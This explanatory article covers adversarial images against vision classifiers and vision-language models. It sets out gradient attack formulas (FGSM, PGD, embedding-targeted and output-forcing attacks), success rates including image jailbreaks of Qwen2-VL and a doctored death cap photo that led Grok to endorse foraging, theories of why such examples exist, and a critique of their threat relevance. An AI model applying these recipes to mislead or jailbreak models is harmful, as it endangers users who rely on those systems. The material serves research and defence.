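# Adversarial images: how manipulated pictures change what vision models perceive and what AI systems then do

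## What a manipulated image is and how vision models read images

An adversarial image is a picture that someone has deliberately altered so that a computer vision model perceives something other than what a person sees. In the textbook case, the alteration is too faint to notice. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) repeats the usual example, in which a network correctly identifies a panda in one photograph but misidentifies the animal in a second photograph that looks the same to a person.

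Researchers have studied the effect since 2013, at first in programs that only labeled pictures. Such images can now also reach vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text together and answer in text, and agents, which act by clicking, buying or moving a robot arm. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) altered a photograph of a death cap, the mushroom that causes most fatal mushroom poisonings, and paired it with a social media post that recommended foraging. When a second user asked Grok, the AI assistant on the platform X, to confirm the recommendation, Grok did so because it had misidentified the death cap still visible in the picture as an edible oyster mushroom.

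### From pixels to an answer

A digital photograph is a grid of pixels, and each pixel is three numbers between 0 and 255, giving the amounts of red, green and blue. A phone picture of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels holds 36 million numbers, far more than a VLM normally works with. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes how one family of openly available models processes an image.

Software first shrinks the picture. Whoever runs the model limits how many tokens, the units of a language model's input, one image may use. With a limit of 280, Gemma's formula reduces the phone picture to 912 by 672 pixels, about 5% of the original number. Each new pixel blends neighbouring pixels from the original, so an attacker's changes have to survive the blending.

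The small picture goes to the vision encoder, the part of the model that turns an image into numbers the rest can use. In the larger Gemma models with an encoder, it cuts the picture into squares of 16 by 16 pixels (2,394 of them here) and represents each square as a list of 1,152 numbers. Over 27 layers, it adjusts each list based on all the others. A list that at first represents a patch of greenish texture can end up representing something closer to "part of a mushroom cap". The model then pools the lists in blocks of nine, which leaves 266. These lists are called embeddings. They are useful because similar content gets similar numbers, so two photographs of oyster mushrooms have similar embeddings even if hardly any of their pixels match.

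The language model receives these embeddings in one sequence with the words of the user's question. Qwen 2.5 VL, an open model from Alibaba, places image vectors among the word vectors, according to *A failure of Imagination* (2026). *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) describes how LLaVA, an early open VLM, used just one matrix multiplication to bring image features to the size of word embeddings. The language model then produces its answer token by token, using both the image and the question.

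In this design, the language model receives the image only as embeddings, never as pixels. As Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*, the encoder determines what visual information reaches the language model. If the 266 embeddings describe an oyster mushroom but the photo shows another species, even excellent reasoning will start from the wrong species.

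A model writes actions as text, just as it writes answers. In an example from Google DeepMind, a user asks for a train ticket to Rome, and the model writes a line in a fixed format that calls a search function with "Athens" and "Rome". The surrounding software then runs the call. An agent that works from a photograph or a screenshot can call functions in the same way, so an error in the embeddings can in principle affect a purchase.

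### CLIP, and why so many encoders resemble it

Most of these encoders are modeled on CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) collected 400 million images from the internet with their accompanying text, and trained an image encoder and a text encoder together. Each training step used a batch of 32,768 images and their captions, which gives about 1.07 billion wrong pairings. Training pushed each image's embedding towards that of its own caption and away from those of the other captions. Closeness is measured by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

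As a result, pictures and phrases share one embedding space. To classify a photograph, one embeds it along with the phrases "a death cap" and "an oyster mushroom", then picks the phrase whose embedding is closer to the photograph's. An attacker can target the embedding of a wrong picture or phrase, and only has to alter the photograph until its embedding is close to that target. CLIP also learned other abilities during training, including reading text inside images. OpenAI published CLIP's weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves, so anyone can download them.

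VLM developers adopted CLIP-style encoders because their embeddings are already tied to language. *Towards Understanding Visual Grounding in Visual Language Models* (2025) lists them as the most common choice. Many later models use SigLIP, a variant that still learns by matching images to captions but uses a different training formula. Google's Gemma 3 uses a SigLIP encoder, according to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), and Alibaba's Qwen3-VL starts from published SigLIP 2 weights, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). Some teams train their own encoder in much the same way. *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026) reports training one to match about 300 million image-text pairs. Outsiders don't know the architecture of closed models such as GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6, and can only infer from the models' behavior whether they work similarly.

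This common ancestry may not last. Most models still use a pretrained encoder, as Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026) note in *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, but the Chinese model Kimi K3's encoder was trained from scratch along with its language model. In the paper's controlled comparison, an encoder trained from scratch did as well as pretrained ones for the same total amount of computation. Other models have no encoder. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4, for example, feeds image patches into the language model after a single matrix multiplication. *Virtual Encoders in Multimodal Transformers* (2026) finds that the early-to-middle layers of such models do an encoder's job instead. The architecture alone doesn't determine whether an image computed against CLIP would mislead such a model.

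### The discovery in 2013

Two groups found the weakness in the same year while looking for different things. Biggio, Corona and colleagues, in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2013, posted online in 2017), came from computer security, where spammers and malware writers adapt to the filters they face. Their main test was a detector that sorts PDF files into harmless and malicious. The attacker starts with a malicious file and changes it step by step, each time in the direction that most lowers the detector's score for maliciousness, while staying within a set distance of the original. They tested an attacker who knows everything about the detector and one who has to train a substitute detector on similar data. They showed that such detectors are easy to evade, and used handwritten digits to illustrate the method visually.

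In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) studied how neural networks generalise from their training examples and how stable their outputs are when the input changes slightly. They found that small changes to photographs of various objects could make a network label them all as ostriches, and they named such inputs "adversarial examples". A picture made to fool one network often fooled others. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) summarises the finding: the errors carried over to networks with a different design or different training data, which suggested that classifiers with excellent test scores had not learned the concepts behind the labels. The 2013 paper was not a security study and did not discuss who would make such pictures or why, an omission that critics later emphasised.

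### The vocabulary of an attack

Suppose an attacker wants an assistant to approve the death cap by mistaking it for an oyster mushroom. The source image is the photograph of the death cap that people will see. The target is the oyster mushroom that the model is supposed to perceive. The perturbation is the set of changes the attacker makes to the pixel values.

The perturbation budget, written ε, is the most that any one value may change, so |x′ − x| ≤ ε for a source value x and its altered value x′. Zhang and colleagues mostly used ε = 8/255, which is 8 steps, or about 3%, of the scale from 0 to 255. A pixel with a red value of 150 can then end up anywhere from 142 to 158. The limit applies to each value separately, so all 1.8 million values in a picture of 912 by 672 pixels can change at once. Pictures with prominent printed text were harder to manipulate successfully, and for some photographs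 of medicine boxes the team raised the budget to 32/255, about an eighth of the scale, which a careful viewer may well notice.

A targeted attack succeeds only if the model perceives what the attacker chose, here an oyster mushroom, while an untargeted attack succeeds if the model makes any error. An untargeted success could be worthless to the poisoner, because a model that mistakes the death cap for another deadly species still warns the user not to eat it. It may be enough for someone who only wants to get a picture past a filter. Targeted attacks are much harder. When Zhang and colleagues altered photographs of ten celebrities so that each would pass for each of the other nine, four commercial models failed to recognise the real person in 84% to 96% of cases but named the intended one in only 22% to 54%. Both ranges are attack success rates, the share of attempts that meet a study's own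 criterion, so a rate is hard to interpret without knowing the criterion.

If the mushroom assistant runs on an open model, the attacker can mount a white-box attack by downloading the weights and calculating which pixel changes will move the embedding. An attack on Grok or ChatGPT is black-box, because the attacker can only send pictures and read replies. Black-box attackers usually compute the picture on a surrogate, a public model such as CLIP that stands in for the hidden one, and then try it on the real assistant. If Grok also identifies the mushroom in the picture as an oyster mushroom, the attack has transferred.

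Instead of making small changes across the whole picture, an attacker who doesn't mind the change being noticed can use an adversarial patch. This is a confined pattern in any colours, often printable, that someone could stick on a basket next to the mushroom. The attacker can also put a card reading "oyster mushroom" in the frame, which takes no calculation and relies on the model's ability to read.

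### Wrong perception, broken rules, planted orders

The death cap picture is an attack on perception. Grok mistook the mushroom for a different one and answered honestly based on that mistake, without breaking a rule or following a hidden instruction.

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model break its safety rules, such as an image that gets it to explain how to poison someone with a death cap mushroom after it refused the same request without the image. A prompt injection is an instruction placed in material the model reads, which the model follows as if it came from the user. For example, someone could add small print to a photograph instructing the assistant to recommend a certain shop whatever the user asks.

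Developers train models to be honest and to refuse harmful requests, which can help against jailbreaks. Zhang and colleagues argue that this training is irrelevant to a perception attack. That seems right, because a more honest model will report its false perception more faithfully.

The model's honesty also limits what an attacker can make it say. The same paper considers an attacker with complete control over images, who can show people one picture and the model another. Even this attacker can't make a model with access to the news answer "who died today?" with "Elon Musk", because no picture makes that the honest answer. An attacker who also controls the question can make the model appear to say that Musk died, by showing people a headline about the death of an unnamed billionaire, showing the model a portrait of Musk, and asking "who is it?"

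These categories overlap in practice. Attackers can also optimise pixel changes to produce a jailbreak, and a perception attack can achieve a jailbreak's usual goal. For example, image generators that had refused to redraw nude photographs as cartoons mostly complied once the perturbation made the photographs register as toys. This is still a perception attack because the models followed their rules, given what they perceived. Official terminology doesn't quite have a place for such cases. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a classification published by the US standards agency NIST, puts evasion (misleading a trained model with altered input) under predictive AI and prompt injection under generative AI, according to the OECD's summary. But a doctored mushroom photo sent to a chatbot is evasion aimed at a generative model.

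### Two views of the danger

Researchers disagree about how much adversarial images matter outside the laboratory. Sceptics see them as a scientific puzzle with little bearing on security. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) asks anyone who studies an attack for security reasons to supply at least one convincing real-world case. Zhang and colleagues defend the newer view that VLMs that advise people and act for them now provide such cases, and that the threat has become practical. The two sides disagree on five questions: whether the attacks work on models the attacker cannot inspect, whether changing what an agent perceives changes what it does, whether the manipulation still works when captured by a camera, whether attackers have easier ways to get the same result, and whether developers can remove the weakness or at least contain it.

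## How small pixel changes replace what a model perceives

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Ian Goodfellow and two colleagues at Google based their account of adversarial images on the fact that a perturbation can change every pixel value at once. In the paper's example, the image classifier GoogLeNet labelled a photograph a panda, then a gibbon after each value had moved by 0.007 on the network's internal scale. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* that an ordinary 8-bit image file can't store this change, because it is slightly less than one step out of 255.

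### Many small changes that add up

The argument starts with the simplest kind of classifier, a linear one, which multiplies each pixel value xᵢ by a fixed weight wᵢ and adds the products to get a score for, say, "gibbon". If an attacker changes each value by ηᵢ, the score changes by the sum of all the wᵢηᵢ. If no value can change by more than ε, the score rises most when every value changes by the full ε, upward where its weight is positive and downward where its weight is negative. With n values and an average weight size of m, the score rises by εmn.

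Take a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for classifiers. It has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. Suppose the values run from 0 to 1, every weight has a size of 0.01, and ε is 8/255. One pixel value can then shift the score by only about 0.0003, but all of them together shift it by

150,528 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 47.

Random changes of the same size mostly cancel, because about half of them push the score up and half push it down. Their typical total grows only with the square root of the number of values:

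√150,528 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.12.

The attacker's pattern is about 388 times as effective as equally faint random noise. A shift of 47 is far more than an attacker needs, because classifiers convert score differences into probabilities exponentially, and a lead of 5 over one other class already gives a probability above 99%. The attacker's advantage grows with picture size, since doubling the width and height quadruples the shift from the attacker's pattern but only doubles the shift from random noise.

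The toy example overstates the effect. If the signs of its weights are random, an ordinary photograph scores only about 2 in either direction, so almost any aligned change would outweigh the content. Training aligns the weights with patterns in real photographs, so the content contributes more to the score. Goodfellow and colleagues also tested a real linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. An ε of 0.25, a quarter of the whole scale, raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. Each value has to change much more in these images because there are only 784 of them.

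Deep networks have many layers with nonlinear steps between them, so the best direction to change each pixel depends on the picture. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that these networks are still too close to linear to resist small pixel changes, because designers make training easier by choosing components that behave linearly over most of their range. They also noted that a deep network, unlike a linear model, could in principle keep its output constant around every training picture, but ordinary training doesn't require it to.

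### From one step to many

Training a network already involves most of the calculation an attacker needs. During training, software computes a number called the loss, which measures how wrong the output is, then works backwards through the layers to find how the loss would change if each weight changed a little. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and carries the calculation back one more step, to the pixels. The result is a gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as each pixel value increases.

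Goodfellow and colleagues proposed using it once:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here J is the loss, θ stands for the weights, y is the correct label, and ∇ₓ J is the gradient with respect to the pixels. The sign function throws away the size of each number and keeps only its direction, so every value moves by exactly ε, up or down, whichever makes the correct label less likely. This "fast gradient sign method" is the linear argument applied to a network as if it were linear. For a targeted attack, the attacker lowers the loss for the target label t instead, a version that *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) sets beside the original:

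x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, t))

A single step worked surprisingly well. At an ε of 0.25, one network misread 89.4% of the altered handwritten digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. On small colour photographs, an ε of 0.1 gave an error rate of 87%. Random noise had little effect, as the arithmetic suggests. When Goodfellow and colleagues added it to a network's training pictures, the network still misread 86% to 90% of the digits that the gradient method had altered.

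The one-step method assumes that the gradient at the original picture remains a good guide all the way to the edge of the budget. Projected gradient descent drops that assumption by taking many small steps and recalculating after each:

xₖ₊₁ = Π(xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, xₖ, y)))

The step size α is a fraction of ε, and the projection Π moves any value outside the permitted range back to the nearest value within it. Suppose a red value starts at 150, with a budget of 8 and a step size of 2. It can rise to 158 in four steps, and it stays there unless its gradient later changes sign and moves it back down. Most of the attacks in the rest of this section are variations on this loop that replace J with a different quantity.

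### Aiming at an embedding

A VLM has no fixed list of labels, so the attacker needs something else to push towards. For the death cap photograph, Zhang and colleagues used the embedding of an oyster mushroom. They looked for the altered picture x′ that makes

Σ cos(f(x′), f(target))

as large as possible, where the sum runs over several public encoders f, and |x′ − x| ≤ ε for every pixel value. In each round, the software runs the altered picture through all the encoders, measures the cosine similarity between each embedding and the target's, finds the gradient of the total, moves every value slightly and clips whatever has gone too far. The team ran 15,000 rounds. For several news photographs, they used the phrase "fake news" as the target.

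Combining several encoders favours changes that work on all of them over changes that exploit a quirk of one, which helps when the attacker can't inspect the target model. An attacker who can inspect it needs only that model's encoder. Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, tried this on four open VLMs. The encoder holds between 1.6% and 18% of the parameters in these models, so the calculation takes little compute. They paired 1,000 photographs with random targets and ran 50 iterations for each.

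In the untargeted version, the models' descriptions no longer matched the original picture in at least 93% of cases. Targeted success ranged from about 2% on Phi-3.5-Vision to 47% on Granite-Vision. These budgets were large, at 13 to 51 steps out of 255, and changes at the upper end would be easy to see. These results alone might suggest that making a VLM perceive a chosen object takes a lot of distortion and often fails anyway.

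### Aiming at chosen words

The attacker can also skip perception and optimise the picture so that the model outputs a particular sentence. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Attention! Your Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated*, maximised the probability of the whole sentence, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

P(y₁ | q, x′) × P(y₂ | q, x′, y₁) × … × P(y_K | q, x′, y₁ … y_K₋₁)

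Here q is the user's question and y₁ to y_K are the tokens the attacker wants the model to output. The gradient now has to pass through the language model as well as the encoder.

Projected gradient descent failed at this when they tried it on LLaVA. They blamed the depth of the calculation, in which each token depends on all the earlier ones, and the abrupt clipping. Their fix was to write each pixel value as

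x′ = a + σ(z) · (b − a),

where a and b are the lowest and highest permitted values and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The software can then vary z freely without ever leaving the budget. They also replaced the plain steps with Adam, a standard optimiser that smooths the gradient over successive steps. With both changes, they got the exact sentence they wanted in 90.25% of attempts on average across four open models. For example, models asked to describe a picture answered with the name of a machine learning conference.

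The same method can jailbreak a model by forcing it to begin its reply with agreement. On one standard set of harmful requests, the attack's success rate against Qwen2-VL rose from 1.7% with unaltered pictures to 99.2% at a budget of 4/255.

A model can output a sentence about a cat without having perceived a cat. The attack optimises the image for one question, and nothing in that optimisation removes the original content from the embeddings, so the model may still describe that content when asked a different question. *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* (Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar, 2026) reports that an earlier white-box attack made LLaVA output a fixed string 94% of the time with pixel changes of at most 4/255, but changes within the same limit couldn't consistently make it assert a false fact.

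### Replacement within four steps

Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar set out to measure the smallest perturbation that can replace the content a model perceives with different content. Researchers had rarely tested targeted attacks of this kind with perturbations below 4/255, and it was unclear whether models were robust to such small changes or the attacks were too weak.

Qwen3-VL, their main model, passes its language model one embedding for each small region of the picture, in four parallel streams. In their method, the attacker resizes the target picture so that the regions line up, then pushes every embedding of the altered picture towards the embedding at the same position in the target, across all four streams. Matching every region makes it harder for old content to remain than matching only an overall summary of the picture, which can get closer to the target's while many regions still carry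 the old content.

They also used a strict test for complete replacement. If the source is a dog and the target is a cat, the model must name the cat as the main object, answer yes when asked whether there is a cat, and answer no when asked whether there is a dog. They asked each question in a new conversation so the model couldn't just stay consistent with its earlier answers. Many earlier studies scored only how much of the target appeared in a description, so a model that reported both animals could do well.

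The results for 469 pairs of photographs were as follows, with the older Qwen2.5-VL, which has a different encoder, as a check.

| Budget | Complete replacement, Qwen3-VL | Confirms the target, Qwen3-VL | Complete replacement, Qwen2.5-VL | Confirms the target, Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 8.7% | 35.0% | 6.8% | 38.8% |
| 4/255 | 38.2% | 80.6% | 33.0% | 79.5% |
| 8/255 | 64.4% | 98.3% | 66.1% | 96.4% |

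At a budget of 16/255, complete replacement on Qwen3-VL reached 72%. Optimising for output words levelled off at about 24% from 4/255 upward. It did well on the question used in training, which asked for the main object, but did badly at getting the model to deny the source. A third method, which pushed the picture's representation as a whole, never achieved a complete replacement. At 16/255 it got the model to deny the source in 31% of cases but to name the target in only about 0.5%. An attack can therefore succeed at removing the old content or installing the new content without doing both.

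Zini and colleagues had a success rate of 25% on a version of Qwen2.5-VL at 51/255, compared with 66% here at 8/255 under a stricter test. The comparison is rough because the studies used different photographs and different numbers of iterations (50 against 500), but the gap is large enough to suggest that low success rates are often due more to a weak attack than to a robust model.

Video was even easier to manipulate. Complete replacement succeeded in 35.9% of 128 pairs of five-second clips at 1/255, where each value can change by at most one step. The model confirmed the target in 70.3% of the clips. The same budget achieved almost nothing on photographs. The reason for the gap is unclear. The number of frames the model sampled made little difference, but the clips came from a different dataset than the photographs, which may account for part of it.

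At 4/255, the attack partly succeeded on 42.4% of the photographs, with the model confirming the target but failing one of the other two questions. When asked for a detailed description, the model often merged the original and target content into a single plausible story, which Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar call semantic fusion. When they altered a film scene to resemble a clip of someone peeling potatoes, the model described a person peeling a cylindrical object with a knife, but placed the action outdoors with the woman and the watermark from the film. It named the main object as a banana, which is in neither clip. Complete replacements could also keep details of the original. In one, a dog became a tabby cat, but the cat lay on the dog's sunlit stone steps. An attack that fails the strict test may therefore still produce a confident and misleading description.

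All of this required white-box access and a picture that reached the model exactly as the attacker had made it. The team didn't test whether the changes survive compression or resizing, or whether they work on other models, and an attacker who needs either would need a larger budget. For video, the model also had to sample the frames the attacker had altered. On LLaVA-1.5 the method didn't converge within its 500 steps. A single language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored all the answers, and nobody checked its scores against human judgement, though yes-or-no questions leave little room for error.

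### Why such images exist

Gradient methods find adversarial images, but they don't explain why so many exist so close to ordinary photographs that the network handles well. One explanation is that networks behave almost linearly. If so, simple linear models should share the weakness, pictures with more pixel values should be easier to attack, random noise should have little effect, and even a single gradient step should often work. The experiments with handwritten digits support much of this. Near-linearity doesn't explain why a network is sensitive to some faint patterns and not others.

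Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked for the cause of adversarial examples in the training pictures. They define a feature as any function f that turns a picture into a number. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if y · f(x) is positive on average, meaning that it tends to point to the right class. It is robust if that average stays positive even when an attacker gives each picture the permitted perturbation that lowers y · f(x) most. Ears and tails are probably robust features. But pictures may also contain faint patterns that correlate with the label "cat" and that a small perturbation can reverse, and training a network only for accuracy does not favour ears over these patterns.

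To test this, they built a training set whose labels look wrong to a person. For each picture, such as one of a dog, they chose another class at random, such as "cat", altered the picture slightly until an ordinary network classified it as a cat, and labelled it "cat". They then trained a new network from scratch on these pictures and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels. The new network classified those photographs with good accuracy, though it should have learned nothing useful if the perturbations were meaningless noise that happened to make the first network misclassify pictures.

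They also ran a harsher version in which each class always turned into one specific other class, so the visible content consistently indicated the wrong class. According to *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026), networks could still learn the faint patterns.

This explanation predicts that the same pictures will fool two separately trained networks, because both learn the same faint patterns. It also predicts that removing those patterns from the training pictures should make a network harder to fool, even with ordinary training. Ilyas and colleagues also confirmed this second prediction. They rebuilt the training pictures to keep only the features that an already robust network used, and ordinary training on them produced a network with considerable robustness. When they used an ordinary network's features instead, the new network was accurate but had almost no robustness.

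I find the relabelling experiment hard to explain away, but it covers only some adversarial images.

Ilyas and colleagues themselves cite work by Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial images from which a new network learns nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* calls such images "adversarial bugs" because their perturbations neither add nor remove predictive features.

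A more recent explanation concerns how networks store what they have learned. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that aren't quite at right angles, an arrangement known as superposition. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, give the reason this could be a weakness. If feature i has strength aᵢ and direction vᵢ, the network's reading of feature j is

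aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ),

where the sum runs over all the other features. The second term is interference. On natural pictures it stays small, because most features are inactive at any one time. An attacker can activate many of them slightly. If 200 features each overlap with "cat" by 0.05, raising each of them by 0.1 adds 200 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 1 to the reading for "cat", as much as a clearly visible cat might. It is the linear argument again, with features in place of pixels.

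If this explanation is right, attacks should follow the pattern of overlaps and disappear when every feature has its own dimension. Stevinson and colleagues tested both predictions in small artificial networks where they knew all the features. The perturbations they found with projected gradient descent had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with the ones their theory predicted. When they gave the network as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. They also found that the share of attacks that carried over from one network to another rose from 5% to 98% as the networks' arrangements of features became more alike.

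Real image classifiers fit this explanation less well. In networks that sorted photographs into ten classes, the overlaps predicted the structure of attacks well when the last layer had only two dimensions (a correlation of 0.89) and poorly when it had ten (0.16). Attacks still succeeded with ten dimensions. Features may have been sharing space in earlier layers, which the experiment didn't measure. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to cause the weakness but isn't necessary for it.

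Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, go further and suggest that superposition may be the main cause. In toy networks with 100 features and 20 dimensions, more superposition made attacks more damaging, and training against attacks reduced superposition. In ResNet18, a real classifier, they could test only the second effect, and only through an indirect measure, because nobody can directly control the amount of superposition in a real network. They argue that a new network can learn from the perturbations in the relabelling experiment because these contain interfering combinations of individually useful features. If so, the experiment's result is consistent with both explanations. A survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), also notes that the evidence from trained networks relies on indirect measures.

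Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, offer a geometric explanation. They measured the dimension of the set of all pictures that a network confidently assigns to one concept. For CLIP, this set had more than 135,000 dimensions out of a possible 150,528, and the set for a string of gibberish was just as large. Natural photographs of one kind of scene vary along only about 20 dimensions. A set that fills nearly the whole space comes close to every picture in it, so a small change to any photograph should be enough to reach any concept. Most pictures in the set look like static to a person. Some of them matched "a photo of a bedroom" with a cosine similarity of 0.6, while real photographs typically reach about 0.3 for a simple description.

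They predicted that networks which resist attacks better would have smaller sets, and found this across 18 networks. Even the most robust network had about 250 dimensions per concept, compared with about 10 for natural pictures in the same test. The measurement may be partly circular, because they sampled each set by starting from random static and changing it until the network was confident. If a network needs only a tiny change to become confident, the samples will fill almost every dimension simply because they are still nearly random static. A high dimension could then be another sign of the network's weakness rather than its cause.

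The explanations are mostly compatible. A network could be packing faint predictive patterns from the data into shared dimensions, and its near-linearity lets small changes to those patterns add up. But the explanations suggest different remedies. Developers should change the training data if its patterns are the root cause, but if the root cause is too many features sharing too few dimensions, they should give networks more dimensions or make them store fewer features.

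### Whether the same changes sway people

If the faint patterns carry real information about cats and dogs, people might respond to them a little too. Elsayed and colleagues tested this with 38 people, who saw each picture for about 63 milliseconds and then chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. The team computed the perturbations on ten networks, with an added layer that imitates the blur of peripheral vision, and used a large perturbation limit of 32/255. People made more mistakes on these pictures than on unaltered ones, or on pictures with the same perturbation turned upside down, which is just as noisy but hardly affects the networks.

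In another test, people had to choose between two wrong labels. For example, they chose between cat and dog for an aeroplane image that the team had altered towards "dog", at 40/255. They picked the attacker's class more often than chance. With unlimited time, people generally still recognised the original object.

Other studies used obviously altered pictures, or synthetic patterns that networks confidently mislabel. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people can often anticipate how a machine will label such a picture. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* disputes the significance of this finding. In its experiments, agreement between people and networks was weak, seemed to come from educated guesses based on features such as colour, and fell to near chance under tighter controls.

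Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, avoided several of these problems. They pointed out that a budget of 32/255 might hide details people need, so they used 2/255 to 16/255 and let people look for as long as they liked. In three experiments with nearly 400 participants each, people saw two versions of one photograph and chose the one that looked more like, say, a cat. In one experiment, the photograph showed neither of two classes and each version was perturbed towards a different one, so people couldn't work out the answer from general image quality.

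When forced to choose between two nearly identical pictures, people picked the one the networks favoured about 3 to 7 percentage points more often than chance, and this bias grew with the perturbation budget. People are therefore slightly sensitive to these patterns, whereas Qwen3-VL, at budgets in the same range, often named the attacker's object and denied that the original was there.

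## The case that these attacks were a research puzzle, not a threat

By 2018, researchers had published dozens of defences against small perturbations, and many of their papers described them as a serious danger to deployed systems. Justin Gilmer, Ian Goodfellow and three colleagues at Google and Princeton disputed that claim in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. Goodfellow had already co-written the 2013 paper that named adversarial examples and a later one that introduced the fast gradient sign method. Gilmer had published on how adversarial errors relate to a model's ordinary error rate.

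Gilmer and colleagues surveyed more than fifty defence papers for their assumptions about the attacker. In nearly all of them, the attacker receives a randomly chosen picture and may alter it only within a small limit. Few mentioned a real-world example, and almost none discussed one at length. The researchers concluded that this literature mostly studied "abstract, toy games that do not relate to any specific security concern". They exempted from this criticism older work on spam and malware, where the attackers were real, and studies of perturbations with a purpose other than security.

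### What attackers can change

Gilmer and colleagues sorted attackers into five classes, based on whether the attacker chooses the starting picture and how the finished picture has to look to people. They tried to find a realistic example of each class.

Some attackers must preserve the content of a particular picture or video. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match, for example, has to get it past software that recognises copyrighted material. The viewers are on the attacker's side and only need to be able to follow the match, so the changes can be obvious. Pirates were already evading detection with odd cropping, large borders and recordings of television screens.

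Other attackers only have to avoid looking suspicious. Suppose a site has banned a group of people, and the group wants to get any one member past its face-recognition cameras. Guards watch for strange behaviour but don't know the banned faces. Any disguise will do if it looks like a real, mostly uncovered face. The size of the change doesn't matter, because the guards have no original to compare it with.

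A spammer has a payload to deliver, such as an advertisement, and can build the message around it in any way that gets through the filter. Some spammers put their text into images they make from scratch. A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone that uses face recognition can hold anything up to the camera, because nobody else is watching.

The last class is the closest to the rules in the defence papers. The attacker is given a picture and must change it so that nobody can tell it from the original. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attackers would face this constraint, but "were unable to find a compelling example that required indistinguishability".

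The argument depends on the difference between attackers who are required to keep their changes faint and those who only prefer to. Its proponents accepted that many attackers would benefit from subtlety, because a faint change is easier to deny and may go undetected for longer. But an attacker who isn't required to use a faint change can switch to a visible one if it fails, or start again from a different picture. A defence that stops only faint changes therefore does little to hinder this attacker.

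### The stop sign

Defence papers most often used the example of a self-driving car that misreads a subtly altered stop sign. Gilmer and colleagues considered how an attacker who wanted to make cars crash at a particular junction would go about it. The attacker could put a bag over the sign, cover it with a picture of a different sign, or knock it over. Knocking it over takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light, from any angle and against every model, whereas a computed perturbation takes expertise and may not transfer to the car's model. Even the best-known experiments with altered road signs used changes that anyone could see.

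The other half of the argument is that cars have to deal with missing and misleading signs even if nobody ever attacks them. Signs blow over in the wind, some junctions lack a sign they ought to have, and pedestrians wear T-shirts with road signs printed on them. Detectors also miss some ordinary signs. Designers have to make the car safe in all these cases, and a car that copes with a missing sign will also cope with many attacks on signs. Gilmer and colleagues therefore saw no obvious benefit in a detector that resists faint perturbations better but recognises fewer unaltered signs.

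This argument is convincing about what attackers need but less convincing about what they might choose, because people will notice and repair a fallen sign, while a subtle change could stay in place for weeks. The paper's general concession about delayed detection applies here, but delay is only an advantage, not a requirement, and an attacker who wants one crash may not care about it.

Other popular examples had similar problems. One paper suggested that drivers could alter their licence plates to fool traffic cameras. But people can review the photographs, and a driver can contest a wrong ticket in court, so a misread plate would mainly ensure that a person looks at it. A driver would do better with a spray that overexposes the plate in photographs, a retractable cover or fake mud, which would also defeat a human reviewer. Another paper described a hypothetical cheque that a machine reads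 as a larger amount than the written one. A bank teller who compared the picture with the transaction would reverse it, so ordinary forgery might work better. At a guarded entrance, specially patterned glasses would fool only the camera, so someone impersonating a particular authorised person would do better with a good prosthetic mask, which could also fool the guard.

In all three cases, a person can look at the same input and overrule the machine. A faint perturbation then works against the attacker, because the person still sees the true content and notices the machine's mistake.

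### What the standard test measures

The defence papers mostly reported one number, the share of test pictures a model gets wrong after software searches for the most damaging perturbation within the budget ε. Gilmer and colleagues thought this number measured the wrong thing, even for someone who takes invisible changes seriously.

One problem is that ε, the budget for how much any pixel value may change, doesn't track what people see. Suppose a photograph shows a dark roof with pixel values around 40 against a bright sky with values around 220. Moving the whole picture sideways by one pixel changes values along the roof's edge by about 180, which is about 22 times a budget of 8. Hardly anyone would notice the shift, but the standard test rules it out as too large. Raising the budget doesn't fix this, because a budget large enough to allow the shift also allows changes that ruin the picture.

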